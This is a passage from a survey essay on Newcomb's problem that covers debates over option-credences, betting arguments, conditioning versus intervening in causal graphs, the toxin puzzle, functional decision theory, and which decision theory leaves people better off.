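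This is close to the answer that James Joyce, a defender of CDT, gave Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT. Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. In his view, people who face them have so much evidence linking their acts to states of the world that they cannot regard their choices as causes, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce (2006), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replied that a person's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of her doing it, so she can create evidence that outweighs what she had before.

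Suppose an agent knows that only 15% of people one-box, and initially gives herself the same chance of doing so. Then she decides to one-box. She is now nearly certain that she will, and rightly so, because the decision that makes her confident also causes her to act. The 15% figure is no longer evidence about what she will do. Her decision can still have causes, and the Predictor may have foreseen every step. Joyce's reply therefore gives her enough control for a real decision, but no control over the forecast. It covers only acts she can perform at once, which is all Newcomb's problem requires.

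### Can she put odds on her own choice?

Alan Hájek uses the term *option-credence* for the probability a deliberating agent assigns to choosing an option. Several philosophers hold that a rational agent has no option-credences, a thesis known as "deliberation crowds out prediction." The thesis allows other people to predict her choice, and allows her to predict it herself before she starts deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn, who later argued for one-boxing on other grounds, wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and says that he does not find it absurd.

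In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberator doesn't give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1 from the strong thesis that she doesn't give them any probabilities at all.

Isaac Levi, the best-known defender of the strong thesis, thinks even the weak thesis is slightly too strong. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he points out that an event with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads will settle at one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it never will. Levi therefore restates the weak thesis as the claim that a deliberator must regard each of her options as a serious possibility.

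The strong thesis matters to EDT because textbooks define the probability of B given A as P(A and B) ÷ P(A). If A is an act and P(A) does not exist, neither does the ratio. Rabinowicz thinks EDT can avoid this problem by starting from conditional probabilities instead of deriving them, since a person may have a definite view of what would follow from each act without having any view of how likely she is to perform it.

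### A bet on the wine

The main argument for the strong thesis begins with betting. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, describe the long-standing practice of measuring a person's degrees of belief by the bets she thinks fair. She pays a price C for a bet and receives a stake S if she wins. She considers the bet fair if she would be equally willing to buy or sell it, and her betting rate is then C ÷ S. If she considers $90 a fair price for a bet that pays $200, her betting rate and her degree of belief are both 0.45.

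Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument as follows. Suppose Emmy is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth $4 more to her. Someone offers her a bet that she will drink red. She can make sure she wins by drinking red, so her choice depends on her net gain from winning, S − C, where S is the payout and C is the cost of the bet. If the net gain is more than $4, she should take the bet and drink red. If it is less, she should refuse the bet and drink white.

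Suppose one bet costs $10 and pays $15, for a gain of $5, and another costs $4 and pays $6, for a gain of $2. Both have a betting rate of two thirds, yet she should take the first and refuse the second. If her willingness to bet reflected a degree of belief, she would treat both bets alike, at least for sums this small. Spohn concluded that she has no betting rate for her own act and hence, if beliefs are betting rates, no probability for it.

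Rabinowicz replies that this works only if Emmy is certain that she will drink red once she has taken the bet. Betting on an act is not the same as deciding to perform it, and she may suspect that she will weaken when the waiter arrives with the white. Let r be her probability of drinking red after taking the first bet. Compared with drinking white and not betting, she ends up $1 better off if she drinks red (a gain of $5, less the $4 she loses by having the wine she likes less) and $10 worse off if she drinks white. The bet is worth taking only if

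r × 1 − (1 − r) × 10 > 0

so r must be above 10/11, or about 0.91. The same calculation for three bets gives:

| Price | Stake | Net gain if she wins | Betting rate | How sure she must be of drinking red after betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $15 | $5 | 0.67 | above 0.91 |
| $4 | $6 | $2 | 0.67 | no level is enough |
| $100 | $105 | $5 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

The first two rows support Spohn's argument, since equal betting rates call for different responses. The argument fails when the first and third rows are compared, because the gain is the same but the third bet requires her to be much surer of herself. Her willingness to bet therefore does depend on a belief about her own conduct. That belief is about what she would do *after* taking the bet, which may be very different from what she expected to do before anyone offered it.

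Spohn's argument can be made without assuming certainty. Offering Emmy a bet that she will drink red gives her a new reason to drink red, and so changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. Rabinowicz objects that a bet on what she will drink next week would also give her a reason to drink it, so by the same argument she could have no probabilities for her future choices either. But Levi, among others, accepts that people can predict their own future choices.

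One possible solution is to imagine that she will forget the bet as soon as she makes it. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of drinking red, a forgotten bet that pays $15 if she does is worth $3 to her, so her betting rate is 0.2, which matches her probability. But if forgetting lets her assign probabilities to next week's wine, it seems to let her assign them to tonight's as well. A defender of the strong thesis can reply that tonight she chooses the bet and the wine at the same moment, so she has no time to forget the bet.

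### Levi's four options

Levi's own argument treats the bet and the wine as a single choice. Suppose someone offers Emmy a bet that pays $10 if she drinks white, the wine she prefers. She has four options, since she can take or refuse the bet and drink either wine. If the bet costs $9.99, her best option is to take it and drink white, which leaves her a cent better off than drinking white without betting. At $10, she breaks even by doing the same. The most she would pay is therefore the full $10 stake, so her betting rate is 1.

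If betting rates are degrees of belief, she is certain that she will drink white. By the weak thesis, red is then no longer one of her options. The same reasoning applies to any choice between a better and a worse option, so the only options a rational person would ever have are the best ones. Rules of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out. Levi finds this unacceptable and concludes that a deliberator should not have option-credences of the kind that determine fair bets.

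Rabinowicz answers that Emmy may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she has any doubt that she will swerve. Similarly, if Emmy thinks she is only 95% likely to drink white after taking the bet, paying $10 for it loses her 50 cents on average. Her fair price for the bet alone is less than $10, so her betting rate is less than 1.

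Levi replies that Rabinowicz has changed the case. Taking the bet and drinking white is a single option, and it counts as an option only if she would carry it out on choosing it. If she considers the bet by itself, unsure whether she will drink white, she is treating the wine as outside her control and is no longer deliberating about it. Levi agrees that she may then have whatever probabilities she likes.

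This is a good defence of the four-option set-up, but it weakens the betting argument. Emmy pays nearly $10 for the bet because she controls the outcome, so her payment is little evidence of how confident she was before the offer. Levi accepts this, writing that the betting rate of someone deliberating does not reveal a degree of belief. He adds that he always meant the argument to be conditional on equating betting rates with degrees of belief. Anyone who rejects that assumption can therefore accept Levi's arithmetic and keep option-credences.

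Hájek disputes the claim that rules of choice would have no use. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, because her evidence about her own rationality is never conclusive. Even if she were certain, she might not yet know *which* option is rational, and the purpose of deliberation is to find out. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone could be sure that she will do the rational thing and still spend a year working out whether that means taking one box. Hájek also notes that an option remains open, in the ordinary sense, to a person who is certain she won't take it. Emmy, for example, is able to drink a shot of petrol, although she never will.

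### Would such probabilities be any use?

Levi also has an argument that does not rely on the betting rates. Probabilities are useful in deliberation because they help determine an option's expected value, and the probability of choosing the option plays no part in that. Emmy may have option-credences without being incoherent, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon". Spohn makes a similar complaint.

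This seems right as a claim about reasons for choice, and even Joyce, who defends option-credences against Levi, agrees. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote Joyce's remark that reasoning of the form "I am likely to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. But Joyce also holds that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do, one that helps make itself true. A half-formed intention is a partial belief, which grows or shrinks as deliberation goes on. Option-credences then help explain how a person comes to act, although she never cites them as reasons.

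An agent's probability for her own choice can also be legitimate without helping her make it. In Hájek's example, someone is weighing job offers from two universities when one dean adds $10,000 to the salary. She would naturally think she is now more likely to take that job, even though she hasn't decided. She also usually knows more about her own inclinations than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could have probabilities for her choice and she could not.

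Banning option-credences would rule out other credences too. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife being worried. He also couldn't assign a probability to the choice of a twin who he believes will choose exactly as he does.

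Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence over lunch and is still thinking it over. Saying that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, and she does not yet have a new figure. If the butler is likely to kill again, her confidence that he will is also unsettled. Anyone who takes time to revise a belief will have gaps like these, and deliberating is a way of revising one's beliefs about what one will do.

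That explains why an option-credence may be unsettled for a while, but Liu and Price think deliberation also excludes prediction for a deeper reason. They draw on Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. When someone asks herself whether she believes it will rain, she normally answers by thinking about the weather, not her own psychology. When she asks herself what she is going to do, she normally answers by considering what would be best to do. Suppose a guest-house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and also whether he expects to order it. While the guest is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by answering the first.

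On this account, deliberation crowds out only predicting oneself from the outside, as one would predict somebody else. Liu and Price allow a deliberator to have credences that come from her own tentative decisions. They also think that much of the dispute is about words. If "credence" includes a figure stored from before she began deliberating, she can still have one. These concessions make their version easier to defend, but it no longer implies that option-credences are impossible or irrational.

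In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova argues that Hájek has undermined much of the support for the strong thesis but missed why people find it attractive. Following Berislav Marušić, Vavova describes someone who is considering training for a marathon and has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she has a 30% chance of sticking to the training, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it, but if she believes she will succeed, she seems to be ignoring the evidence.

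Suppose instead that she never breaks resolutions, but places in the marathon are allotted by a lottery and she has a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker would offer the same odds in both cases. The runner should treat them differently, because she can decide to keep training but can't decide to win the lottery. If she treats her persistence as a matter of luck, she is mistaken about what she controls and may cause her own failure.

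Vavova concludes that deliberation *complicates* prediction. The runner should not ignore her record, since it shows that training is hard and that she may need help, but she should not give it the same weight as the bookmaker does. Vavova admits that it is unclear how to express this in probabilities. One suggestion is that the runner may be more confident of success than the statistics warrant, and another is that she should treat the statistics as weaker evidence when the outcome is up to her. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) similarly finds something right in the opposition to self-prediction but denies that this rules out all use of self-predictions in deliberation.

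According to Vavova, the complication grows with the difficulty of the act. Leaving $1,000 on a table takes far less willpower than months of training, so Vavova's argument gives someone facing the Predictor little reason to distrust an estimate of what they will choose.

### The two-boxer's own leaning

Levi believes that the crowding-out thesis disposes of Newcomb's problem. He takes the Predictor's skill to be the high probability of each choice given the matching forecast, but EDT needs the probability of each forecast given the choice. To derive the second from the first, the person must have probabilities for the forecasts, and these imply probabilities for her own options. If she can't have those, Levi argues, the case is not a proper decision problem and can't set CDT against its rivals.

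The calculation is correct, as a formula from Rabinowicz shows. Let a be her probability of one-boxing and q her probability that the Predictor forecast it. Suppose that the forecast is 90% likely to be right given either choice, and that each choice is 90% likely given the matching forecast. Then:

q = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

a = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

The only solution is a = q = 0.5, so a person who believes all four figures already has an option-credence. But EDT needs only the figures for the forecast given the choice, which Neal's version of the problem provides. Given only those figures, a could have any value or none. The two kinds of accuracy can also be very different. In Neal's population, the Predictor is right about most one-boxers, although most of its one-boxing forecasts are wrong. Newcomb's problem therefore survives even if the strong thesis is true.

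If the strong thesis is false, a two-boxer may treat her own leaning as evidence about the forecast. If she notices that she is inclined to one-box, she can infer that the Predictor probably noticed it too. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes two ways to make this inference. In *free* updating she holds fixed what each act would show about the state of the world, while in *constrained* updating she holds fixed how likely each state makes each act. Joyce associates free updating with a libertarian view of free will and constrained updating with a compatibilist one. He leans towards the second but doesn't claim to have a decisive argument for it.

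Applied to Newcomb's problem, with the 90% figures above as the starting point, the two methods give different chances of finding the million:

| Her probability of one-boxing | Chance of the million (free) | Chance of the million (constrained) | CDT's margin in favour of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.125 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.875 | $1,000 |

If she thinks she is 80% likely to one-box and updates freely, CDT values one-boxing at $740,000 and two-boxing at $741,000. If she then comes to think she is 80% likely to two-box, the values fall to $260,000 and $261,000. Her leaning can greatly change the amount she expects, but CDT always values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing.

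CDT recommends two-boxing even if she has no probability for the forecast. If the strong thesis is true, she can't have one, for the same reason that Hájek's traveller can't have a probability for his wife's being worried. In this example, a value of 0.74 for q would fix a at 0.8. Without a value for q, she can't calculate CDT's expected values, but two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every possible value of q, so she can still compare the two acts.

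Joyce discusses a harder case, by Andy Egan, in which you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and doing nothing 0. You have a 30% chance of having a brain lesion that would make you miss. Of people with the lesion, 70% shoot, compared with 10% of people without it.

Shooting initially has an expected value of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, so CDT ranks it above doing nothing. But shooting is evidence of the lesion. If you became certain that you would shoot, your probability of having the lesion would rise to 0.75 and the value of shooting would fall to −5. Joyce holds that you should not act on the first calculation, because it ignores the evidence that your own preference for shooting provides, and that you should keep deliberating until further evidence of this kind no longer changes the values. Deliberation then ends when the lesion is 50% likely and the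 two acts are equally good, at which point your probability of shooting is 0.6 with free updating and 0.4 with constrained updating. Option-credences can therefore matter to CDT when your leaning is evidence about which act would have better effects, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is evidence only about how much money you are likely to find.

Her leaning could matter more under EDT. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes an attempt by Jeffrey and Ellery Eells to bring EDT closer to causal intuitions by looking at what a person learns while deliberating. Philosophers call it the "tickle" defence, after the slight inclination that she can feel and others can't see. If the Predictor detects only this inclination, and she knows exactly what it is, her final choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. The million is then equally likely whichever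 way she chooses, so EDT recommends taking both boxes too. Neal's condition on self-knowledge excludes this case because the condition covers what she knows about her own deliberation.

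## Is a choice an outside intervention or an effect of earlier causes?

Some of the causes of Emmy's choice in Newcomb's problem also influenced the Predictor's forecast. When she works out what she would gain by taking one box, she can treat her choice as an effect of her character, which makes it evidence of what the Predictor saw in her, or as an outside intervention with no earlier causes, in which case it isn't evidence of anything that came before. Statisticians draw this distinction precisely, and since the 1990s philosophers have used it to explain what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

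### Conditioning and intervening

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A simple graph of Newcomb's problem has four variables: Emmy's disposition, the forecast, her act and the money she gets. Arrows run from the disposition to the forecast and the act, and from each of those to the money. No arrow joins the forecast and the act, since neither influences the other.

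Under the *causal Markov condition*, two variables in the graph can be correlated only if one causes the other, they have a common cause, or they have a common effect that someone already knows about. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern illustrates the last case with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with different suppliers. Normally, whether her lunch was contaminated is no evidence about her dinner. But if she wakes up with food poisoning and then learns that the lunch was fine, she should suspect the dinner. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the act are correlated because they have a common cause.

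*Conditioning* on a variable means learning its value and revising the probabilities of everything correlated with it. *Intervening* on a variable means setting its value from outside. To calculate the result of an intervention on a causal graph, you delete every arrow into the variable, fix its value and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) illustrates the difference with an imaginary gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, in a world where smoking does not cause cancer. Learning that a woman smokes raises the probability that she has the gene, and therefore the probability that she will get cancer. If an experimenter made her smoke, her smoking would not be evidence about her genes, and her risk of cancer would stay the same.

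Write D for Emmy's disposition, F for the forecast and A for her act. The probability of any combination of the three is

P(D) × P(F given D) × P(A given D)

If something sets her act from outside, the act no longer depends on her disposition, so the last factor drops out:

P(D) × P(F given D)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(A) for an intervention on A, to distinguish it from simply learning that A happened.

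### One example, three calculations

Suppose half of all people are disposed to one-box and half to two-box, and Emmy doesn't know which disposition she has. People act on their disposition 95% of the time, and the Predictor reads it correctly 95% of the time.

If Emmy conditions on one-boxing, she becomes 95% confident that she has the one-boxing disposition. The million is there if she has that disposition and the Predictor read it correctly, or if she has the two-boxing disposition and the Predictor misread it. The chance of this is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. If she conditions on two-boxing, the chance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095.

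Intervening on her act doesn't change how unsure she is of her disposition, so the chance of the million is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, whichever act she considers.

She could also consider an intervention on her disposition, which would change both the forecast and her act. With the one-boxing disposition, she has a 95% chance of the million and a 5% chance of taking the extra $1,000 anyway, which is worth another $50. With the two-boxing disposition, she has a 5% chance of the million and a 95% chance of taking the extra $1,000. The expected values are:

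| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | $905,000 | $96,000 |
| Intervening on the act | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Intervening on the disposition | $950,050 | $50,950 |

EDT conditions on the act, while the causal-graph version of CDT intervenes on it. Intervening on the agent's disposition instead shows why even a causal decision theorist would want to have the one-boxing disposition before she meets the Predictor.

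### Is deciding an intervention?

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their account, both sides can follow the same rule, choosing the option with the highest expected value given that you choose it, but the two sides disagree about what the option is. A one-boxer conditions on the event of taking one box, while a two-boxer conditions on an action that brings that event about and treats this action as an intervention.

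In the graph, the intervention is a new variable with an arrow to the act and no arrows leading into it. Neither the intervention nor the forecast causes the other, and they have no common cause. They have a common effect, the money, but Emmy doesn't yet know how much she will get. The intervention and the forecast are therefore independent by the causal Markov condition, which makes intervening to take both boxes worth $1,000 more than intervening to take one. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the related formal thesis that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

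*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) takes the idea that CDT is about interventions and extends it to people who have looked into crystal balls or travelled in time. According to Stern, Hitchcock also defends a "causal decision metatheory", on which anyone facing a decision problem should use a causal model to state what they assume about its causes and exactly what they are asking. For example, the three calculations for Emmy use one set of assumptions to answer three questions.

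But Emmy has little reason to believe that she is intervening, because an intervention would be uncorrelated with the forecast, and she knows that the Predictor is good at forecasting people like her. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, describes how a two-boxer might reply. Perhaps a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the model causes it, and standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, Emmy should be confident that she is not making a genuine choice, but should choose as though she were.

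This defense of two-boxing has a serious drawback, because its advice to Emmy applies to a situation she believes she isn't in. It also resembles Jeffrey's view that Newcomb problems are not really decisions, and a compatibilist would reject it.

Stern also finds a gap in Glymour and Meek's argument. The causal Markov condition applies to objective chances, which a person may not know. Suppose two meteorologists each estimate the chances of rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, which are causally unconnected. One puts both chances at 80% and the other at 40%. You know one of them is right but have no idea which, so you think bad air in Shanghai is 60% likely. Then you see rain in New Orleans. Rain is twice as probable if the first meteorologist is right, so you should now think bad air in Shanghai is two-thirds likely. The rain is evidence of bad air for you, even though the two events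 are independent according to both meteorologists.

Emmy could be in the same position. If she suspects that one-boxing interventions and one-boxing forecasts are either both common or both rare, then her own intervention is evidence about the forecast, although neither affects the other. Stern responds by further restricting what counts as a genuine choice. Under *chance transparency*, a choice is genuine only if the person is certain what her chance of choosing each option is. Her choice then can't be evidence for one hypothesis about the chances over another, because every hypothesis she considers gives it the same probability. But she then has the sort of belief about her own choice that Levi thinks a deliberating person should not have.

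Chance transparency doesn't help people who already know something about the effects of their choice. In Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birthweight, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby. Given that the baby will be underweight, smoking would be good news, because it would be evidence against the genetic condition. Like Fiona's lunch and dinner, smoking and the condition have a known common effect, so they are correlated even if her smoking is an intervention. But smoking can't change her baby's genes, so CDT advises her not to smoke if she dislikes it at all.

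To deal with this case, Stern considers a stronger requirement, *chance indifference*, under which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. The woman should then reason as though an outside cause had made her baby underweight, because learning the baby's weight in the ordinary way would make her options unequally likely. Under this requirement, almost no one in Newcomb's problem would be making a genuine choice, including people who have a 95% chance of acting on their disposition. Stern leaves open whether these requirements are acceptable, and says that anyone who finds them too demanding may have "the beginnings of a novel argument against causal-decision-theoretic recommendations".

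### Two-boxing without interventions

Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that the necessary interventions may not exist. Suppose a person's disposition completely determines her act, and the Predictor makes mistakes only because it reads dispositions imperfectly. Then nothing independent of her disposition can change what she does, so there is no intervention for her to condition on. She lacks libertarian freedom, but she still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots face decisions too, and almost nobody thinks they have libertarian freedom.

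Even where interventions exist, they may be the wrong thing to evaluate. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in a person's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition, so they are interventions in the technical sense, but she cannot control them. Knowing how much money people get when a muscle twitch makes them take one box does not help someone decide. In the numerical example, the graph would be the same whether the 5% of people who act against their disposition changed their minds or merely twitched.

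Schwarz concludes that causal decision theorists can avoid using interventions by returning to Lewis's formula, which averages over hypotheses about what depends on what. Emmy assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two such hypotheses, that the million is in the box and that it isn't. If she treats her act as an ordinary event within each hypothesis, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000.

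Intervening on her act gave the same figures, but this calculation deletes no arrows. A two-boxer can therefore accept that her choice is an effect of earlier causes, some of which the Predictor detected. She only needs to claim that nothing she does now affects what is in the box. Schwarz's argument removes the most direct reason to think that CDT must place the chooser outside the causal order.

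### Eells and Spohn

Eells's version of the tickle defence also reaches two-boxing while conditioning on ordinary acts. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) explains his argument with a graph in which an unknown common cause influences both the forecast and Emmy's state of mind as she decides. Her state of mind, made up of her beliefs, her desires and the intention she forms, is the complete cause of her act. If she knows her state of mind, it *screens off* her act from the forecast, meaning that her act is no further evidence of what the Predictor foresaw.

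The numerical example works in a similar way if Emmy knows her disposition. If she knows she is disposed to one-box, the chance of the million is 0.95 whatever she does, so one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000. If she knows she is disposed to two-box, the figures are $50,000 and $51,000. EDT therefore recommends two-boxing in both cases. Stern notes that this fails if the Predictor bases its forecast partly on whether she will follow through on her inclination, since her act then gives her evidence about the forecast that her inclination didn't.

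Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976 and still considers himself a causal decision theorist, but he now thinks the theory recommends one-boxing. In his graph, Emmy's decision causes both the forecast and the act, and there is no hidden cause behind her state of mind.

Spohn explains the difference with two stories about smoking. In the first, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove the gene. In the second, the desire itself causes lung cancer, and smoking plays no part. A rational person who knows this shouldn't have the desire, and so shouldn't smoke. Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem is like the first story and Spohn's is like the second.

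The main model for Spohn's argument is the *toxin puzzle*, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading device will check for this intention, and the reward depends only on the result, not on whether you drink. You know in advance that by noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems that you can't form the intention.

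Spohn replies that most decision theorists fail to distinguish a decision from the act that carries it out. If you make up your mind at noon, the device has already taken its reading, so you shouldn't drink. But the scientist is asking you to decide before midnight. A decision made then causes both the reading and the drinking, so you are choosing between getting $10,000 with a few hours of sickness and getting neither. Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, then do so at noon without reconsidering.

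Spohn uses the term *reflexive decision graph* for a graph that includes the decision as a separate variable. All its arrows represent ordinary causation and run forward in time. In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision to both the forecast and the act.

Most decision theorists use a simpler graph that leaves out the decision, which is the common cause of the forecast and the act. The forecast and the act are still correlated, and the usual way to record this is to draw an arrow from the earlier variable, the forecast, to the later one, the act. But CDT, as Spohn and Pearl formulate it, deletes all arrows leading into acts, so the correlation would disappear from the calculation. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the forecast. The arrow stands for the missing common cause, not for backward causation. He argues that this is the only consistent treatment,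 because if the decision had an effect that came after the act, the arrow from the act to that effect would remain, and timing alone shouldn't make a difference.

The argument does not really depend on the backward arrow, which looks suspicious. If Emmy's present decision did cause the forecast, a two-boxer would agree that she should decide to take one box. But she seems to decide too late. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, whereas the chooser in Newcomb's problem starts deliberating when the boxes are already in front of her.

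Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply because she is rational, and that she discovers this by deliberating. He compares the commitment to your belief that no wild polar bears live in Africa, which you probably held before you thought about it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

The weakness is more serious in Neal's version of the problem, where the person has plenty of time after the Predictor has filled the boxes to reconsider what she was inclined to do. Spohn would have to reply that someone who might reconsider hasn't yet decided, because he defines a decision as including a refusal to reopen the question. But then a person who is still weighing the arguments in front of the boxes hasn't decided either, and she should take both boxes for the same reason that a late decider should not drink the toxin. Spohn's argument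 therefore supports one-boxing only for people who had settled on it before the forecast.

### Choosing an act or a rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents commitments of this sort without having to specify when a person made them. In a *mechanised* causal graph, every ordinary variable has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is the agent's *decision rule*, such as "take one box". An arrow from the decision rule to the mechanism of the forecast represents the Predictor's skill.

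MacDermott and colleagues then define three decision theories by what each one calculates from the graph. Write U for utility, A for the act, R for the decision rule and O for whatever the agent has observed:

EDT: the expected value of U given A and O

CDT: the expected value of U given do(A) and O

FDT: the expected value of U given do(R)

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or modelled. FDT also relies on a logical notion of causation, but one-boxing in Newcomb's problem doesn't require it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who intervenes on her decision rule will one-box even if she recognises only physical causes.

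FDT also ignores what the agent has observed. This matters when both boxes are transparent and the Predictor puts in the million if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take one box on seeing it. EDT and CDT both account for the money the agent sees, so both recommend taking the extra $1,000. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who follow this advice find the million only 1% of the time and average $11,000. Agents with the rule "take one box if the million is there, and otherwise take both" average $990,010.

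The calculations also correspond to different experiments. Someone could estimate EDT's figures by watching people like Emmy play the game and recording what one-boxers and two-boxers win. Estimating CDT's figures would require assigning acts to the players at random, in a way the Predictor couldn't foresee. A third experiment would assign decision rules at random. If we use Emmy's numbers and treat her disposition as the rule, people who took one box would average about $905,000 in the first experiment and $500,000 in the second. In the third, people assigned the one-boxing rule would average $950,050, counting the 5% who took both boxes anyway.

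All three averages would be correct, so one-boxers and two-boxers can agree on them. But Emmy is a player, not the experimenter, and the graph does not determine which experiment is the best guide to what she should do.

### Which theory would leave people better off?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, thinks that arguments about which decision theory is best have suffered because writers seldom define what it means for a theory to do well. He proposes judging theories from the point of view of a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow the same one, perhaps through education. A theory's score is the average utility people would have if they all followed it.

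Sjölander's model includes one variable for the decision theory a person follows and another for what she believes about her situation, to keep her beliefs separate from the facts. He also notes that the expected values in EDT and CDT, as usually defined, are averages over a population. He therefore adds *personal decision theory*, under which each person should do what she expects to be best in her own case.

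Suppose that smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%, and that a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If everyone follows CDT and knows only these percentages, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory and knows how smoking would affect them individually, only the people it would benefit smoke, so everyone gets a good result and the average is 1.

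Sjölander proves that if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects their utility only through their acts, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory scores at least as well as any theory. Correct beliefs are a strong assumption for personal decision theory, because each person must know exactly what would happen to her whichever act she chose, including, in Newcomb's problem, what is in the opaque box. She can reach a verdict without this knowledge, though, since two-boxing is $1,000 better for her whatever the box contains.

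Newcomb's problem may also break the assumption that a theory affects utility only through acts. The Predictor might detect which theory a person follows from her eye movements, body language or brain activity, so Sjölander draws an arrow from the theory to the forecast. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ (delta) the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. He assumes that the Predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Compared with EDT, CDT then gains people x from the transparent box and loses them z × Δ from the opaque one, so it scores higher if

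Δ < x ÷ z

With the usual prizes, x ÷ z is 0.001. Suppose a person's theory completely determines her disposition, she always acts on that disposition, and the Predictor reads it correctly 95% of the time. Then Δ is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9, and people who follow EDT are $899,000 better off on average.

A theory on which people should choose at random could beat both. For example, if the Predictor forecast two-boxing only for people who were more likely than not to two-box, people who tossed a fair coin would average $1,000,500. Nozick's rule against leaving the choice to chance excludes this.

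EDT recommends one-boxing when the correlation between forecasts and choices exceeds the same threshold of 0.001. Δ is the effect of changing people's theory, and it can be zero even when that correlation is large. For example, Neal's Predictor might forecast people's choices from their height and brain volume. In one of his invented populations, it correctly forecasts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But teaching people EDT would not change their height or brain volume. If the Predictor kept using its old figures, Δ would be zero, and everyone who switched from two-boxing to one-boxing would lose $1,000.

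Two-boxers can accept all of Sjölander's results. Making people follow a theory before the Predictor examines them is much like intervening on their disposition, and causal decision theorists can welcome a disposition to one-box without recommending the act. Sjölander's measure ranks theories that a policy-maker might teach. A person standing in front of the boxes could consistently hope that her school had taught her EDT and still conclude that she should take both boxes.

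## Do two-boxers overlook that they are part of the system being predicted?

A two-boxer can say that her character caused both her choice and the prediction, and still take both boxes. Some one-boxers doubt that she believes this when she chooses. They suspect that she then thinks of her choice as uncaused, and forgets that the Predictor has already examined whatever will produce it.

The charge that two-boxers overlook that they are part of the system being predicted combines a claim about psychology with an argument for one-boxing. Two-boxers might be overlooking a fact that makes no difference to what they should do, or they might be aware of it and still draw the wrong conclusion.

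### Three versions of the charge

In the May 2026 essay *Recursive thinking, Newcomb's problem, and free will*, felipec traced the disagreement to how comfortable people are with *recursion*, in which something refers to or depends on itself. In felipec's view, people take both boxes because they believe in free will and think they could do something other than what the Predictor foresaw, so they can't conceive of a common cause behind the forecast and the choice. Introducing the essay on a forum, felipec wrote that a proper understanding of "embedded agency" must incline people towards the correct choice of taking one box.

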